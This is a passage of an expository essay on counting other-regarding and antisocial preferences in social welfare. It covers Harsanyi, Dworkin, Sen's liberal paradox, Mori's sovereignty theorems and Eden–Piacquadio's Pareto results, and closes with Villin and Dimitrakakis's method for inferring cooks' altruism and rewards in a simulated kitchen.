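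By Ng's reasoning, the 200 units that the victim's friends lose should count if they consist of grief, but the spectators' 1,000 units should count too if they consist of enjoyment. The total is then +300, the same as Hare's. An evening's entertainment makes a spectator's life better even if it is cruel, just as sleep lost to envy makes Alice's life worse. Ng allows that governments may have to ignore many felt external preferences because of practical difficulties and bad side effects. That would let him ban the spectacle, but for reasons that, like Hare's, depend on the facts.

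Harsanyi's 1977 rule excludes the spectators' enjoyment because it excludes hostile feelings as well as hostile wishes. His argument from goodwill is a reason to ignore hostility, felt or unfelt, but not affection. Ng's argument about double counting instead supports ignoring all unfelt concern, whether kind or hostile, while counting everything people feel. Anyone who wants to count the friends' grief and ignore the crowd's pleasure must therefore make the moral judgement that pleasure in cruelty deserves no weight, and an argument about double counting can't replace that judgement.

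### Envy of an unjust advantage

Harsanyi lists envy and resentment alongside sadism, but people sometimes envy an advantage that the other person should not have. The poorer players at Warwick resented the large gifts that others had received for having surnames early in the alphabet. A planner who gave this resentment no weight might seem to be ignoring a fair complaint.

Dworkin can take the complaint seriously without counting the resentment. In The New York Review of Books in July 1976, he replied to a reader who had asked whether welfare programmes and charity did not also depend on external preferences. He answered that an official who says equality is a virtue makes an ideal argument, which others can accept or reject on its merits, whereas an official who says that most people prefer equality relies on external preferences. Dworkin objected only to treating the popularity of such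 preferences as a justification, and pointed out that nobody could be a liberal without holding some.

On this view, an official could declare the gifts at Warwick arbitrary and share them out, whether or not the poorer players minded. A woman who does not know that her employer underpays her would have as strong a claim as a colleague who is furious about it. The colleague's fury may alert an official to the injustice without making it any greater.

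Harsanyi has more difficulty, because his theory contains no standard of justice apart from social utility. Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, describes his reply to Amartya Sen's complaint that the theory was not egalitarian enough. Harsanyi said it would be as egalitarian as the society whose preferences it added up. But this reply relies on external preferences. Excluding resentment removes some of society's dislike of inequality, and excluding every external preference removes all of it. Inequality would then matter only through its effects on people's own lives, for instance because an extra dollar does more for a poor person. Harsanyi could still defend fair procedures as rules that give people good incentives, but the players with the wrong surnames would probably say that the gifts were unfair to them whatever the incentives.

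### Who decides what is antisocial

Heath accuses Harsanyi of contradicting his own respect for people's preferences by correcting irrational ones, not by excluding malicious ones. Heath argues that whoever decides which information is relevant and how much reflection is enough will inevitably use their own standards. One example is the biblical Naboth, who refused a good offer from King Ahab for his vineyard. An official who believed that Naboth's "true" preferences favoured the sale might force him to accept. Heath also wonders whether Harsanyi's theory would make two dentist visits a year compulsory.

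The objection is weaker against excluding malice. An official who makes Naboth sell overrules him about his own life, whereas one who ignores a neighbour's wish to see Naboth ruined doesn't interfere with the neighbour's own life. Under preference autonomy, each person's wants are the test of what is good for that person, so the neighbour has no authority over what is good for Naboth. To that extent, excluding malice is consistent with Harsanyi's starting principle. But a friend who wishes Naboth well has no such authority either, so preference autonomy fits excluding all external preferences better than excluding only hostile ones.

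Officials would still need to know which preferences are about a person's own life. In 1992 Harsanyi used the example of a sports fan who is pleased by a victory because he wanted his team to win. The fan doesn't play, so his wish is for other people's success, which makes it external by Dworkin's definition. It is also slightly hostile, because he wants the opponents to lose, but hardly anyone would call it antisocial.

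Harsanyi excludes only "clearly" antisocial preferences, which leaves many cases undecided. A murder victim's family may want the killer to spend his life in prison, and neighbours may want a bar closed because they dislike its customers. If a prejudiced majority decides which preferences are antisocial, it may describe its own hostility as moral concern and the minority's anger as resentment. Dworkin's test is harder to abuse because it depends on whose goods a preference is about, not on whether the preference is decent. But it also excludes kind preferences, and it is unclear how to apply it when people express contempt as a preference for certain company.

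Sen and Williams report that the economist James Mirrlees suggested ignoring some of the unhappiness that one person's conduct causes another if the second person could simply decide not to be unhappy about it. The victim's friends could not decide to stop grieving, so their loss would count, but so would the envy that keeps Alice awake. The suggestion also doesn't cover the spectators' enjoyment, because it applies only to unhappiness.

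### Laundering preferences

The political philosopher Robert Goodin called such exclusions "laundering" in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguishes input filters, which keep certain preferences out of the calculation, from output filters, which let every preference in but forbid certain results. Harsanyi uses an input filter. A constitutional right not to be hurt for entertainment is an output filter, because it would stop the spectacle even though the spectators' preferences still counted and the total was still +300. Dworkin uses both, counting only personal preferences where he can identify them and relying on rights where he can't.

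An output filter does not require anyone to know why people want what they want. Robbie could obey a rule against damaging Bob's property even if it couldn't tell how much of Alice's behaviour is envy. But hostile preferences still affect every decision that no rule covers. If the rules allow the council to run a noisy road past either of two houses, the road will go past the house of the family with more enemies.

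Goodin also argues that people can launder some of their own preferences. They have more than one set of preferences, including preferences about which of their wants should guide them, and they often act on more principled ones when they take part in a public decision. For example, someone who would privately enjoy a neighbour's ruin may be ashamed to ask the town council for it. The experiments on nastiness in groups give this some support, since people destroyed less of others' money when they had to discuss and justify their decisions. But having to give reasons in public may also teach people to present envy as a concern for fairness. It also does not restrain people who are proud of their hatred, whose preferences Harsanyi had most reason to exclude.

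## Sen's example of the disputed book and two results of 2026

A right not to be hurt for entertainment can override the preference of a majority, and Amartya Sen proved that a much smaller right can override a preference that everyone shares. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) was concerned with choices that seem to be nobody else's business. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white, and a "nosey" majority should not decide whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

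### Prude, Lewd and a single copy

Sen's example has two readers, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel at the centre of a British obscenity trial in 1960. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks that would do less harm. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would get more pleasure from the thought of Prude having to read it.

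| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide about his own reading. The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it affects only Prude's reading, so society should share his preference that nobody read it. The choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it affects only Lewd's reading, so society should share his preference to read it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto condition society must prefer that too.

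These three judgements form a circle, so whichever option society picks, it ranks another one higher. If nobody reads the book, society has overruled Lewd about his own reading. If Prude reads it, society has overruled Prude about his. If Lewd reads it, both men would have preferred that Prude read it. A second copy would not help, because the same three options would still exist.

Sen's theorem generalizes the example. If at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, and the Pareto condition holds, then every method of ranking options for a society produces such circles for some combination of people's preferences.

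The circle depends on both men being meddlesome. If each cared only about his own reading, both would prefer Lewd to read the book rather than Prude, and the Pareto condition would be consistent with their rights. If only Prude were meddlesome, Lewd would want the book for himself, and the two men would no longer agree that Prude should have it.

Suppose Prude would lose 1 unit of well-being by reading the book and Lewd would gain 1 unit by reading it. Russell's formula produces both men's rankings if each has a caring factor of −2 towards the other. The sum of their utilities is then 1 if Prude reads the book, 0 if nobody does and −1 if Lewd does. Robbie would therefore give the book to Prude, even though their combined well-being is lowest in that outcome. The rankings don't prove malice, though, because Prude may believe that the book would corrupt Lewd, and Lewd may believe that it would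 do Prude good.

### Ways to break the circle

One response is to weaken the rights. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a person should be taken to waive a right if using it would backfire. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, and Prude likes that even less. Prude therefore gives up his right, which breaks the circle, and he reads the book. This is a strange result for liberalism, since Prude reads a book he hates because Lewd would have liked it. Prude also hasn't actually agreed to waive his right, and a planner has only worked out that he would be wise to do so.

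Another response is to let the two men trade. A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) calls Prude reading the book their "joint first preference" and concludes that the Pareto principle requires it. That is an overstatement, because Prude's first preference is that nobody read it, and the Pareto principle only rules out Lewd reading it. Still, if the men freely sign a contract under which Prude reads and Lewd abstains, it is hard to see what a liberal could object to, since each has used his right as he wished.

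However, such a contract would be hard to keep. Once Lewd has promised to abstain, Prude would rather leave the book on the shelf, and somebody would have to check that he was reading it and not just turning the pages. Enforcing the contract would require more intrusion into private life than the rights were meant to allow. Trading also becomes impractical when thousands of people have opinions about one another's reading. Finally, preferring an outcome is different from agreeing to it, so a society that assigns the book to Prude because both men rank that outcome higher has not obtained their consent.

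The remaining response is to weaken the Pareto condition. Tuzet (2023), in *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*, redefines it using John Stuart Mill's harm principle and a distinction between internal and external preferences. If only the men's preferences about their own reading count, Lewd gets the book. Another approach inspired by Mill uses the Pareto condition to choose the best code of rights, then applies it only to choices people make within that code. Either way, society will sometimes choose one option when every member prefers another.

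Some economists avoid the paradox by assuming that people don't have the combinations of preferences that cause it. This shows when the paradox won't arise, but it doesn't help a society that contains Prude and Lewd. Mapping Ignorance reports a later result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who proved that rights can still conflict with the Pareto condition even when people can describe and understand the same events differently. Some had hoped that allowing for these differences would soften the paradox.

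### Mori's first theorem

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives up the Pareto condition and works out what follows if rights like Prude's cover everything that affects one person alone. A social outcome specifies an individual outcome for each person, such as what they consume or which school they attend. Mori's condition, individual sovereignty, requires that when two options differ only in what happens to one person, society ranks them as that person does. Sen required this for only one pair of options per person, whereas Mori requires it for every such pair, including lotteries. A society that makes a passenger wear a seatbelt when she would rather take the risk violates sovereignty, even though she and society both want her to avoid injury.

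Write v_A for Alice's self-regarding utility, the part of her utility that depends only on her own outcome. By Mori's Theorem 1, a society that satisfies sovereignty and the axioms of expected utility must maximise

a × v_A + b × v_B + …

where a, b and the rest are fixed positive numbers. This resembles the weighted sum in Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, except that Harsanyi's sum contains people's full utilities, including their feelings about each other.

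The theorem assumes that people don't care how their own outcomes are correlated with other people's. If two lotteries give Alice the same chances, and give everyone else the same chances, she is indifferent between them. Her utility must then be one number for her own outcome plus another for everyone else's. By sovereignty, society must also be indifferent between the two lotteries, so its utility also splits into a part for Alice and a part for the others. The same is true for each person, so society's utility is a sum with one part per person. If only Alice's outcome varies, society must rank all the lotteries as she does, and expected utility theory allows this only if society's part for Alice is a positive multiple of v_A plus a constant.

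In Sen's example, such a society ranks Lewd reading the book first, nobody reading it second and Prude reading it last, whatever the weights. It would also release the forgotten 10,000 dollars to Bob, since only Bob's outcome is at stake and Alice's envy doesn't count. The theorem covers both hostile and kind preferences, and society doesn't have to tell them apart. It can learn v_A from choices that affect only Alice. Those choices reveal nothing about her caring factor, but society doesn't need to know it here.

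### Where the first theorem stops

The assumption about correlation excludes some kinds of envy. Suppose a coin toss decides Alice's and Bob's bonuses. Under one plan, both get 10 on heads and nothing on tails. Under the other, Alice gets 10 on heads and Bob gets 10 on tails. Each has the same chance of a bonus under both plans. In Russell's linear formula, Alice's average utility is also the same, so the theorem allows the kind of envy it describes. But if Alice feels envy only when she is behind, she will prefer the first plan, because the second gives her a one in two chance of getting nothing while Bob gets 10. The Fehr–Schmidt function, the standard model of how people behave in laboratory games, also violates the assumption unless both its parameters are zero, so Mori's theorem does not cover it.

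Without this assumption, sovereignty can lead to a contradiction. Suppose Bob feels no envy but takes pride in being ahead, so he prefers the second plan. Bob's chances are the same under both plans, so Alice should decide, and she chooses the first. Alice's chances are also the same under both, so Bob should decide, and he chooses the second. Gibbard found this kind of conflict in 1974. If one neighbour wants her walls to match the other's and he wants his to differ from hers, no choice of colours respects both their rights. In Mori's model, people can still care about correlations among other people's outcomes, for example by preferring that two strangers win or lose together.

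A further limit arises when outcomes are scarce. An executor who must hand out the whole estate can't change Alice's share without changing Bob's, so no two divisions differ for only one sibling. Sovereignty then never applies, and the executor may divide the estate however she likes. Mori's example is three people who must occupy three houses. Alice may rank the assignments that give her house a first and those that give her house c last. She might like a best, or she might like c best for herself but care even more that one of the others has it, and no choice among the assignments would reveal which. One vacant house is enough to solve the problem, because people can then move one at a time. The disputed book doesn't raise the problem because it can stay on the shelf.

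Sovereignty also depends on what counts as part of a person's outcome. If Bob can see Alice's pink walls from his kitchen, one could count the view as part of his outcome, and the colour would no longer be her decision alone. The theorem can't determine what should count. If a nosy majority persuaded the planner to count its discomfort as part of its own outcomes, it would regain much of the influence that sovereignty took away.

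Two people who disagree about probabilities may each believe that a choice affects only his own prospects, and they may want opposite things. Mori therefore restricts sovereignty to lotteries whose odds everyone agrees on. Under a mild extra condition, society still maximises a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted combination of its members' beliefs.

### Letting people's concern for each other set the weights

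Theorem 1 does not determine the weights, which matter whenever a decision helps one person and hurts another. Mori proposes to derive them from people's feelings about each other. For example, someone who gives money to one charity and not to another has implicitly compared the people each would help.

For this step he assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of all the self-regarding utilities, with a positive weight on every person. To find Alice's weight in society, one multiplies together the weights that all n people give her, including her own, and takes the nth root. This is a geometric mean. Theorem 2 shows that with three or more people it is the only rule that meets three conditions:

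- When only some people's outcomes are at stake, society's ranking depends only on how everyone feels about those people.
- If all members have the same preferences, society has them too.
- It makes no difference who holds which preferences, so Alice's concern for herself counts no more than anyone else's concern for her.

An ordinary average would fail because it can give inconsistent exchange rates. Suppose one person thinks a gain for Alice is worth two equal gains for Bob, and another thinks it is worth half of one. The average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so Alice's gain seems to be worth more than Bob's. If we measure Bob's gain in terms of Alice's instead, the average is again 1.25, and his seems to be worth more than hers. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

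An advantage of the rule over Robbie's sums is that multiplying anyone's whole utility function by a constant doesn't change the result, so society doesn't need to know how large each person's utility is. The kind Alice and the kinder but envious Alice, who make identical choices, therefore have the same influence.

However, the rule can reject a policy that everyone supports. In Mori's example, Bob and Carol care about Alice as much as about themselves, but hardly at all about each other:

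U_A = v_A + v_B + v_C

U_B = v_A + v_B + 1/8 × v_C

U_C = v_A + 1/8 × v_B + v_C

All three give Alice a weight of 1, so her weight in society is 1. Bob's weights are 1, 1 and 1/8, so his weight in society is the cube root of their product, which is 1/2. Carol's is also 1/2. One possible policy takes 17 units of self-regarding utility from Alice and gives 16 each to Bob and Carol.

| Whose ranking | Alice's −17 counts as | Bob's +16 counts as | Carol's +16 counts as | Total |
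|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −17 | +16 | +16 | +15 |
| Bob | −17 | +16 | +2 | +1 |
| Carol | −17 | +2 | +16 | +1 |
| Society | −17 | +8 | +8 | −1 |

All three want the policy, but society rejects it. Bob and Carol both value one unit for Bob and one for Carol, taken together, at 1.125 units for Alice, and Alice values them at 2. Society values them at only 1, which is less than any of the three do.

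The geometric mean breaks the Pareto condition because of the other requirements that Mori places on the weights, not because of sovereignty. When everyone's concern for others follows those others' own wishes, adding up full utilities gives a positive weight to each self-regarding utility. A plain sum would therefore satisfy both sovereignty and the Pareto condition. In the example, a planner using it would approve the policy by a margin of 17. A planner could thus accept Mori's first theorem and reject the second.

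There are good reasons to hesitate over the second. It leaves out anyone who is indifferent to somebody else, as well as sadists and people whose envy and pride outweigh their affection. Kerschbamer's test found a sizeable minority of such people in broad samples. Applying the formula to them anyway wouldn't help. If one person gives Carol a weight of zero, the product is zero, and society ignores her. Mori notes that the positive weights could be small, but small weights have large effects in a small group. If two people out of three give Carol a weight of 1 and the third gives her one millionth, her weight in society is only 0.01.

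The theorem also assumes that people want for others what those others want for themselves, with the same attitude to risk. This assumption doesn't hold for Prude and Lewd, or for the donors who preferred to give a smoker nicotine patches.

Mori worries most that society inherits its members' prejudices. Suppose half the population gives members of a minority a quarter of the weight it gives other people, and the other half treats everyone alike. The minority's interests then count half as much as other people's. Popularity also affects how much a person counts. In a village of 100 where people give friends a weight of 0.5 and strangers 0.01, someone with ten friends counts about 48 per cent more than someone with none. Sovereignty excludes external preferences from each person's own affairs, but under the geometric mean they still count whenever interests conflict, which is when Dworkin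 most wanted to exclude them. Mori suggests that if the rule describes how legislatures behave, it helps to explain why societies also have courts and constitutions.

### Keeping the Pareto condition instead

*The Ethical Mirror* (Eden and Piacquadio, 2025; Mori cites a 2026 version) takes the opposite approach. Simpson (2026) reports in *Can fair decisions be calculated?* that Maya Eden, an economist at the University of Zurich, likes to start from principles that nearly everyone shares. One is the Pareto condition, which she states in terms of whether people are better off rather than what they prefer.

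In Eden and Piacquadio's model, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on her own consumption, and an ethical part, which depends on how consumption is distributed across society. They prove that if society's ranking satisfies the Pareto condition, it must closely match people's ethical views. By Mori's account, the ethical parts determine the ranking almost entirely. In particular, people's dislike of inequality among strangers sets tight bounds on how strongly the ranking may disfavor inequality.

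An example with many people shows why such a modest condition can have so large an effect. Suppose that, of a million people, half are rich and half are poor. A reform would take 100 dollars from each rich person and give each poor person somewhat less, because some money is lost on the way. Everyone values a dollar for a poor stranger at 1 cent of their own money and a dollar for a rich stranger at half a cent. Each person has only her own income at stake, but she has views about 999,999 others.

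If the poor get 90 dollars each, a rich person loses 100 dollars of her own but values the effect on everyone else at about 200,000. Everyone therefore supports the reform, and a society that cared only about total income would violate the Pareto condition by rejecting it. If the poor get only 40 dollars each, even they oppose the reform. Everyone supports it above 50.02 dollars and everyone opposes it below 49.99, so under the Pareto condition, society's own attitude to inequality can affect the decision only between those two amounts.

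The bounds are so tight because the people in this example care a great deal about strangers in total. The Greensboro survey suggests that people's concern for everyone else in their state adds up to only about four times their concern for themselves. If we scale the weights down to match, support is unanimous only above about 88 dollars and opposition only below about 36. The Pareto condition would then settle the clearest cases and leave many ordinary tax reforms undecided.

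Disagreement also loosens the bounds, since the condition applies only when everyone agrees. In *Equity and Efficiency Tradeoffs in Other-Regarding Preferences*, Bos, Drupp and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much people differ. They had 357 people in Hamburg and Magdeburg make choices that changed their own payment and those of two others. These choices show how much a person would give up to make the other two more equal, and how much to make them richer. The first amount divided by the second shows how she trades off equality against total income. This ratio is zero for someone who cares only about the others' total and one for someone who cares only about the poorer of them. In the tax reform example, it is one third for everyone.

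In the early results, two or more models of preferences fitted equally well for 67 of the 156 participants. Bos and colleagues conclude that people often weigh others' incomes by their rank, but differ widely in how strongly they do so. If people's ethical views differ that much, a society could satisfy the Pareto condition and still have to choose between those views.

### Unanimous meddling

Eden and Piacquadio also conclude that if people are paternalistic about each other's choices, society must be paternalistic too. Suppose each of 1,000 people loses 1 unit of utility, on balance, by wearing a seatbelt, but gains 0.01 for every other person who wears one. If a law makes everyone wear one, each person gains 9.99 units from the others' belts and loses 1 from her own, so everyone favours the law. Society should pass it according to the Pareto condition, but not according to sovereignty,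 since each belt affects only the person who wears it, and she would rather do without.

This is Sen's example with more people and a nicer motive. No choice of weights can reconcile the two principles here, because the law lowers the self-regarding utility of all 1,000 people.

Other economists have looked for rankings between these extremes. In *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, Segal and Zhou (2026) note that people may refuse to compromise with preferences they consider wrong, for instance because those preferences harm others. In one of their two methods, each person combines everybody's preferences after correcting the ones she objects to, and society bases its ranking on the results. This method doesn't require an official list of antisocial preferences, but Prude would correct Lewd's preferences and Lewd would correct Prude's, so it gives people another way to interfere in each other's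 lives.

*Fair social orderings with other-regarding preferences* (Decerf and Van der Linden, 2016) is one of a small group of papers that bring such preferences into the theory of fair allocation, without using gambles. Later work in this group lets people's concern about equality or about their own relative position count. Marc Fleurbaey has defended counting concern about relative position on the grounds that reaching a certain position can be part of someone's plan for her own life. On that argument, a wish to be ahead would count, but a wish for some group to fail regardless of one's own position would not. A planner would still have to distinguish the rival from the sadist to apply it.

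Eden told Simpson that discovering that no policy satisfies every principle is useful, because people then have to ask which one they would relax. I find the Pareto condition most convincing when it means, as Eden says it does, that everyone is better off. If Prude reads the book, his life goes worse and Lewd's goes no better, so the two men's agreement is a weak reason to make him read it. I am less comfortable dismissing agreement about taxes. Mori's paper opens with a wealthy person who supports higher taxes out of concern for fairness. A society that respects sovereignty counts what this person would lose and ignores her wish to pay, except perhaps in setting the weights. If it follows the Pareto condition instead, it can respect a unanimous wish for higher taxes, but it must also make everyone wear a seatbelt.

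## An algorithm that infers how much three cooks care about each other

Mori's society can learn Alice's self-regarding utility from choices that affect only her, but people who work together make few such choices. If Alice passes a colleague a tomato, she may want him to do well, or she may like clearing her end of the counter. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis work out when an observer can tell these motives apart, and test a method for doing so on three simulated cooks.

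### A reward and an altruism level for each cook

Call the cooks Alice, Bob and Carol. Two of them work each shift. At every step, each receives an intrinsic reward, which depends on the state of the kitchen and on that cook's own action. Alice wants to cook soup, Carol wants to deliver it, and Bob wants to do both. Each cook also has an altruism level, λ, which plays the same part as Russell's caring factor. When Alice works with Bob, she acts on the combined reward

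R_A = r_A + λ_A × r_B

where r_A and r_B are the intrinsic rewards. In larger groups, λ multiplies the average of the others' rewards. If everyone has a λ of −1, the combined rewards always add up to zero and the shift is a pure contest.

The cooks plan ahead, and each responds to how the others behave. They sometimes make mistakes, but they choose better actions more often than worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total reward the cook can expect after taking it, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. When all the cooks respond to each other this way, they are in what economists call a quantal response equilibrium.

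### Why one pairing is not enough

Suppose Alice loses 0.3 utility by giving up a tomato, and Bob gains 1 by cooking it. If her λ is 0.5, the gift is worth −0.3 + 0.5, or 0.2, to her. But she might instead be selfish and get 0.5 from seeing a tomato at the other end of the counter. The gift would then also be worth 0.2 to her, and she would make it just as often, so watching more shifts with Bob would not show which explanation is right.

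The same trick works for any behaviour by a single pair of cooks. Let r̄_B(s) be Bob's average intrinsic reward in situation s, given how he acts when he works with Alice. Alice's behaviour depends only on the sum r_A + λ_A × r̄_B(s). An observer can therefore set her altruism to zero and add λ_A × r̄_B(s) to her intrinsic reward, then do the same for Bob. If intrinsic rewards can take any form, the observer can explain everything the pair does by assuming that both cooks are selfish and have unusual tastes.

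Suppose Alice then works a shift with Carol, who gains only 0.2 from the tomato. With a λ of 0.5, Alice loses 0.2 by giving it away, so she will usually keep it. If she just likes tomatoes at the other end of the counter, giving it away is still worth 0.2 to her, and she will do it as often as before. If she gives for the warm glow, she would also treat Bob and Carol alike, so comparing the two shifts would distinguish this motive from altruism.

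Another ambiguity remains even if the observer knows everyone's altruism. One could add a bonus for picking up a plate and a matching penalty for putting it down, and a cook's best plan would stay the same. In general, if φ assigns any number to each situation, an observer can add

γ × (average φ of the next situation) − φ(current situation)

to a cook's reward without changing her behaviour, where γ is the discount on future rewards. But the next situation depends partly on her partner. A bonus and penalty that cancel out when Alice works with Bob will usually not cancel out when she works with Carol.

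### The rank condition

The paper's main theorem makes this precise. Let S be the number of possible situations. For each action a that Alice can take, let T_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one when Bob is her partner, and let T′_a be the same table for Carol. With I as the identity matrix, stack the blocks

[ I − γT_a , I − γT′_a ]

on top of one another, one for each action. The rank condition requires the resulting matrix to have rank 2S − 1, which means that all but one of its 2S columns are independent. This is the highest rank it can have, because adding a constant to the value of every situation with Bob and subtracting it from every situation with Carol always cancels out. The simulated kitchen has 3,420 situations and five actions, so the matrix has 17,100 rows and 6,840 columns, and its rank would have to be 6,839.

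The observer can determine every altruism level exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if there is one more agent than a group can hold and each agent appears in two groups that satisfy the condition (Theorem 1). For cooks who work in pairs, this means three cooks and three pairings.

The proof rules out two ways that a change in Alice's altruism could go undetected. Adjusting her own rewards to compensate fails because the adjustment that works with Bob doesn't work with Carol. An observer could also double her λ and halve Bob's and Carol's rewards without changing her predicted behaviour, but Bob and Carol would then care half as much about their own goals and be predicted to pursue them less reliably than they do.

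That last step assumes all the cooks are equally prone to mistakes. If Bob is just clumsier than the others, he will seem to want things less, and the observer may overestimate how strongly Alice feels about him to compensate.

The proof takes for granted a condition the theorem also needs, that Alice can affect how well her partners do and that they do well in different situations. If Bob and Carol each gain the same amount on average in every situation, whatever Alice does, her altruism never gives her a reason to act differently, so her actions can't reveal it. The rank condition doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how her partners' actions change the kitchen, not what they gain. Cooks who want different things from the same pot will normally meet the extra condition.

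### From demonstrations to rewards

The rank condition is hard to check when people make mistakes and the observer can't choose who works together. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore recommend observing whatever groups are available and using Bayesian inference, which weighs each possible explanation by how well it fits the observed behavior and how plausible it was beforehand.

Their method first estimates how the cooks behave, without considering their motives. For each pairing, it samples policies that could have produced the recorded actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Where records are few, the method assumes that a cook has no strong tendency toward any action.

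The method then considers candidate explanations, each consisting of an intrinsic reward function and an altruism level for every cook. For each candidate, it calculates how a cook with those motives would respond to her partner, and measures the gap between this response and the policy from the first stage. The weight of a candidate is proportional to

prior plausibility × exp(−c × gap)

where c sets how strictly the method expects people to act in their own interests as they see them. Suppose Alice passes the tomato nine times out of ten in some situation. A candidate that predicts 85 per cent has a gap of about 0.01 there, and one that predicts 50 per cent has a gap of about 0.37. If c is 10, the better candidate gets about 36 times as much weight. The method multiplies the weights from all the pairings, so an explanation that fits Alice's shifts with Bob but not her shifts with Carol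 loses out.

Villin and Dimitrakakis first tried this on randomly generated games with three players at a time, drawn from a pool of four. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the average error in altruism was 0.024 when the method had data from several groups and 0.352 when it had data from one. A slower variant, which assumes that the players are in equilibrium, had an error of only 0.059 with a single group. This is surprisingly low if selfishness can always explain one group's behaviour. The method only allowed rewards between 0 and 1, a limit that real people's rewards don't have, while altruism could range from −5 to 5. This probably explains the low error, because many of the selfish explanations would have needed rewards outside the permitted range.

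### The kitchen

The kitchen is a small version of the video game Overcooked. Cooks fetch tomatoes, fill the pot, collect plates and deliver soup. They can help each other by passing ingredients across a table, or get in the way by blocking the pot. In the experiment, all three cooks were indifferent or slightly antisocial, with altruism levels drawn at random between −0.25 and 0.

Each method received 1,000 demonstrations. These came either from Bob and Carol alone or from all three pairings in equal shares. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced Bob or Carol with an artificial helper. A helper in Carol's place, for example, maximised

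(estimate of r_C) + λ × (estimate of r_B)

for whatever λ the experimenters chose, while Bob pursued his own true reward. They compared his results with those he would get from an ideal helper that knew everyone's rewards.

| Method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in partner's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, three pairings | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pairing | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
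| MAMQL, one pairing | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the cook's behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted MAMQL, an earlier method for inferring the rewards of several agents at once, to include altruism, but they did not extend it to several pairings of cooks. With one pairing, it estimated altruism about as well as the new method did, so most of the new method's improvement seems to come from watching the cooks with different partners.

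The altruism figures may be less precise than they look. If random guessing means picking a level anywhere between −5 and 5, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26. That is slightly more than the whole range the cooks' levels came from, so the method might not be able to identify the least friendly cook. This matters less for the helper, which uses only the estimated rewards and takes its λ from the experimenters.

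### How a kind helper can do harm

With MAMQL's estimates, the partner's results did not improve as the helper's λ increased, and in some cases they got worse. Entangled estimates can easily have this effect. Suppose Bob sometimes blocks the delivery counter because he dislikes seeing Carol succeed. Someone who has only watched the two of them together might conclude that Bob enjoys a blocked counter. If a helper acting on that conclusion takes Carol's place, it will block the counter to please him, and it will do so more often the more weight it gives to his supposed enjoyment. Because Bob really wants to deliver soup, the extra weight leaves him worse off.

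Copying a cook's behaviour also fails, because the copy reproduces the antisocial habits in the demonstrations and has no λ to raise.

When the estimates are separate, a robot can help Bob cook and deliver without acting on his dislike of Carol. A planner who wants to count only people's own well-being needs separate estimates like these.

### What a single number leaves out

The simulated cooks behave as the algorithm assumes people do, so the experiment shows that the method works if the model is right. Real cooks may be friendly to people who have less than they do and hostile to people who have more, as the inequality-averse people in money games seem to be, and no single λ could describe such cooks. Even when the model fits, λ combines caring, envy and malice into one net figure, as the ratio in Russell's example does.

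The cooks also know one another's intrinsic rewards from the start. If Alice gradually discovered that Bob hated tomatoes, she would stop passing them to him, and an observer might think she had become less kind. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this assumption reasonable for people who know each other well, but it is less reasonable for strangers. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), a system for simulating traffic, rejects it for drivers, who can't see where other people are going and so can realistically care only about others' safety and comfort.

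Finally, the algorithm assumes that each cook treats everyone alike. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents an earlier model without this assumption, meant to explain how children learn whose interests matter from watching a few adults. In that model, the weight that Alice gives to Bob depends on their relationship: whether he is family, belongs to her group, has a history of mutual help with her, or is just another person. A learner who sees that Alice favours her brother can guess how she will treat a cousin she has never met. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar values, which helps when it has seen little of any one person.

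In simulations with 20 agents, the learner quickly worked out the values of its family and group but remained unsure about outsiders, whom it rarely saw. Its task was easier than that of the observer in the kitchen, because it knew how much each option was worth to everyone and only had to infer the weights. The weights also could not be negative, so the model cannot represent malice or envy.

The new method is also hard to scale. It requires a model of how every action changes the kitchen, and the graphics processor's memory could hold at most 3,420 situations.

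### Drivers and players in real data

The best-known attempt to infer such weights from real behaviour comes from research on self-driving cars. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which expresses a person's concern for others as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other driver's reward)

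At 0 degrees a driver is selfish, at 45 degrees she gives both rewards equal weight, and at 90 degrees she cares only about the other driver. At −45 degrees she is competitive and wants to beat him. Dividing the weight on his reward by the weight on hers gives tan φ, which corresponds to λ.

Schwarting and colleagues learned drivers' reward functions from recordings of an American highway, then analysed 92 merges. For each driver, they calculated the path she would take at various angles and chose the angle whose path was closest to the one she took. Compared with a model in which drivers don't react to each other, the error in predicted positions was 5 per cent lower with selfish but responsive drivers, 18 per cent lower with the best fixed angle for each interaction, and 25 per cent lower with an angle that could change during the interaction.

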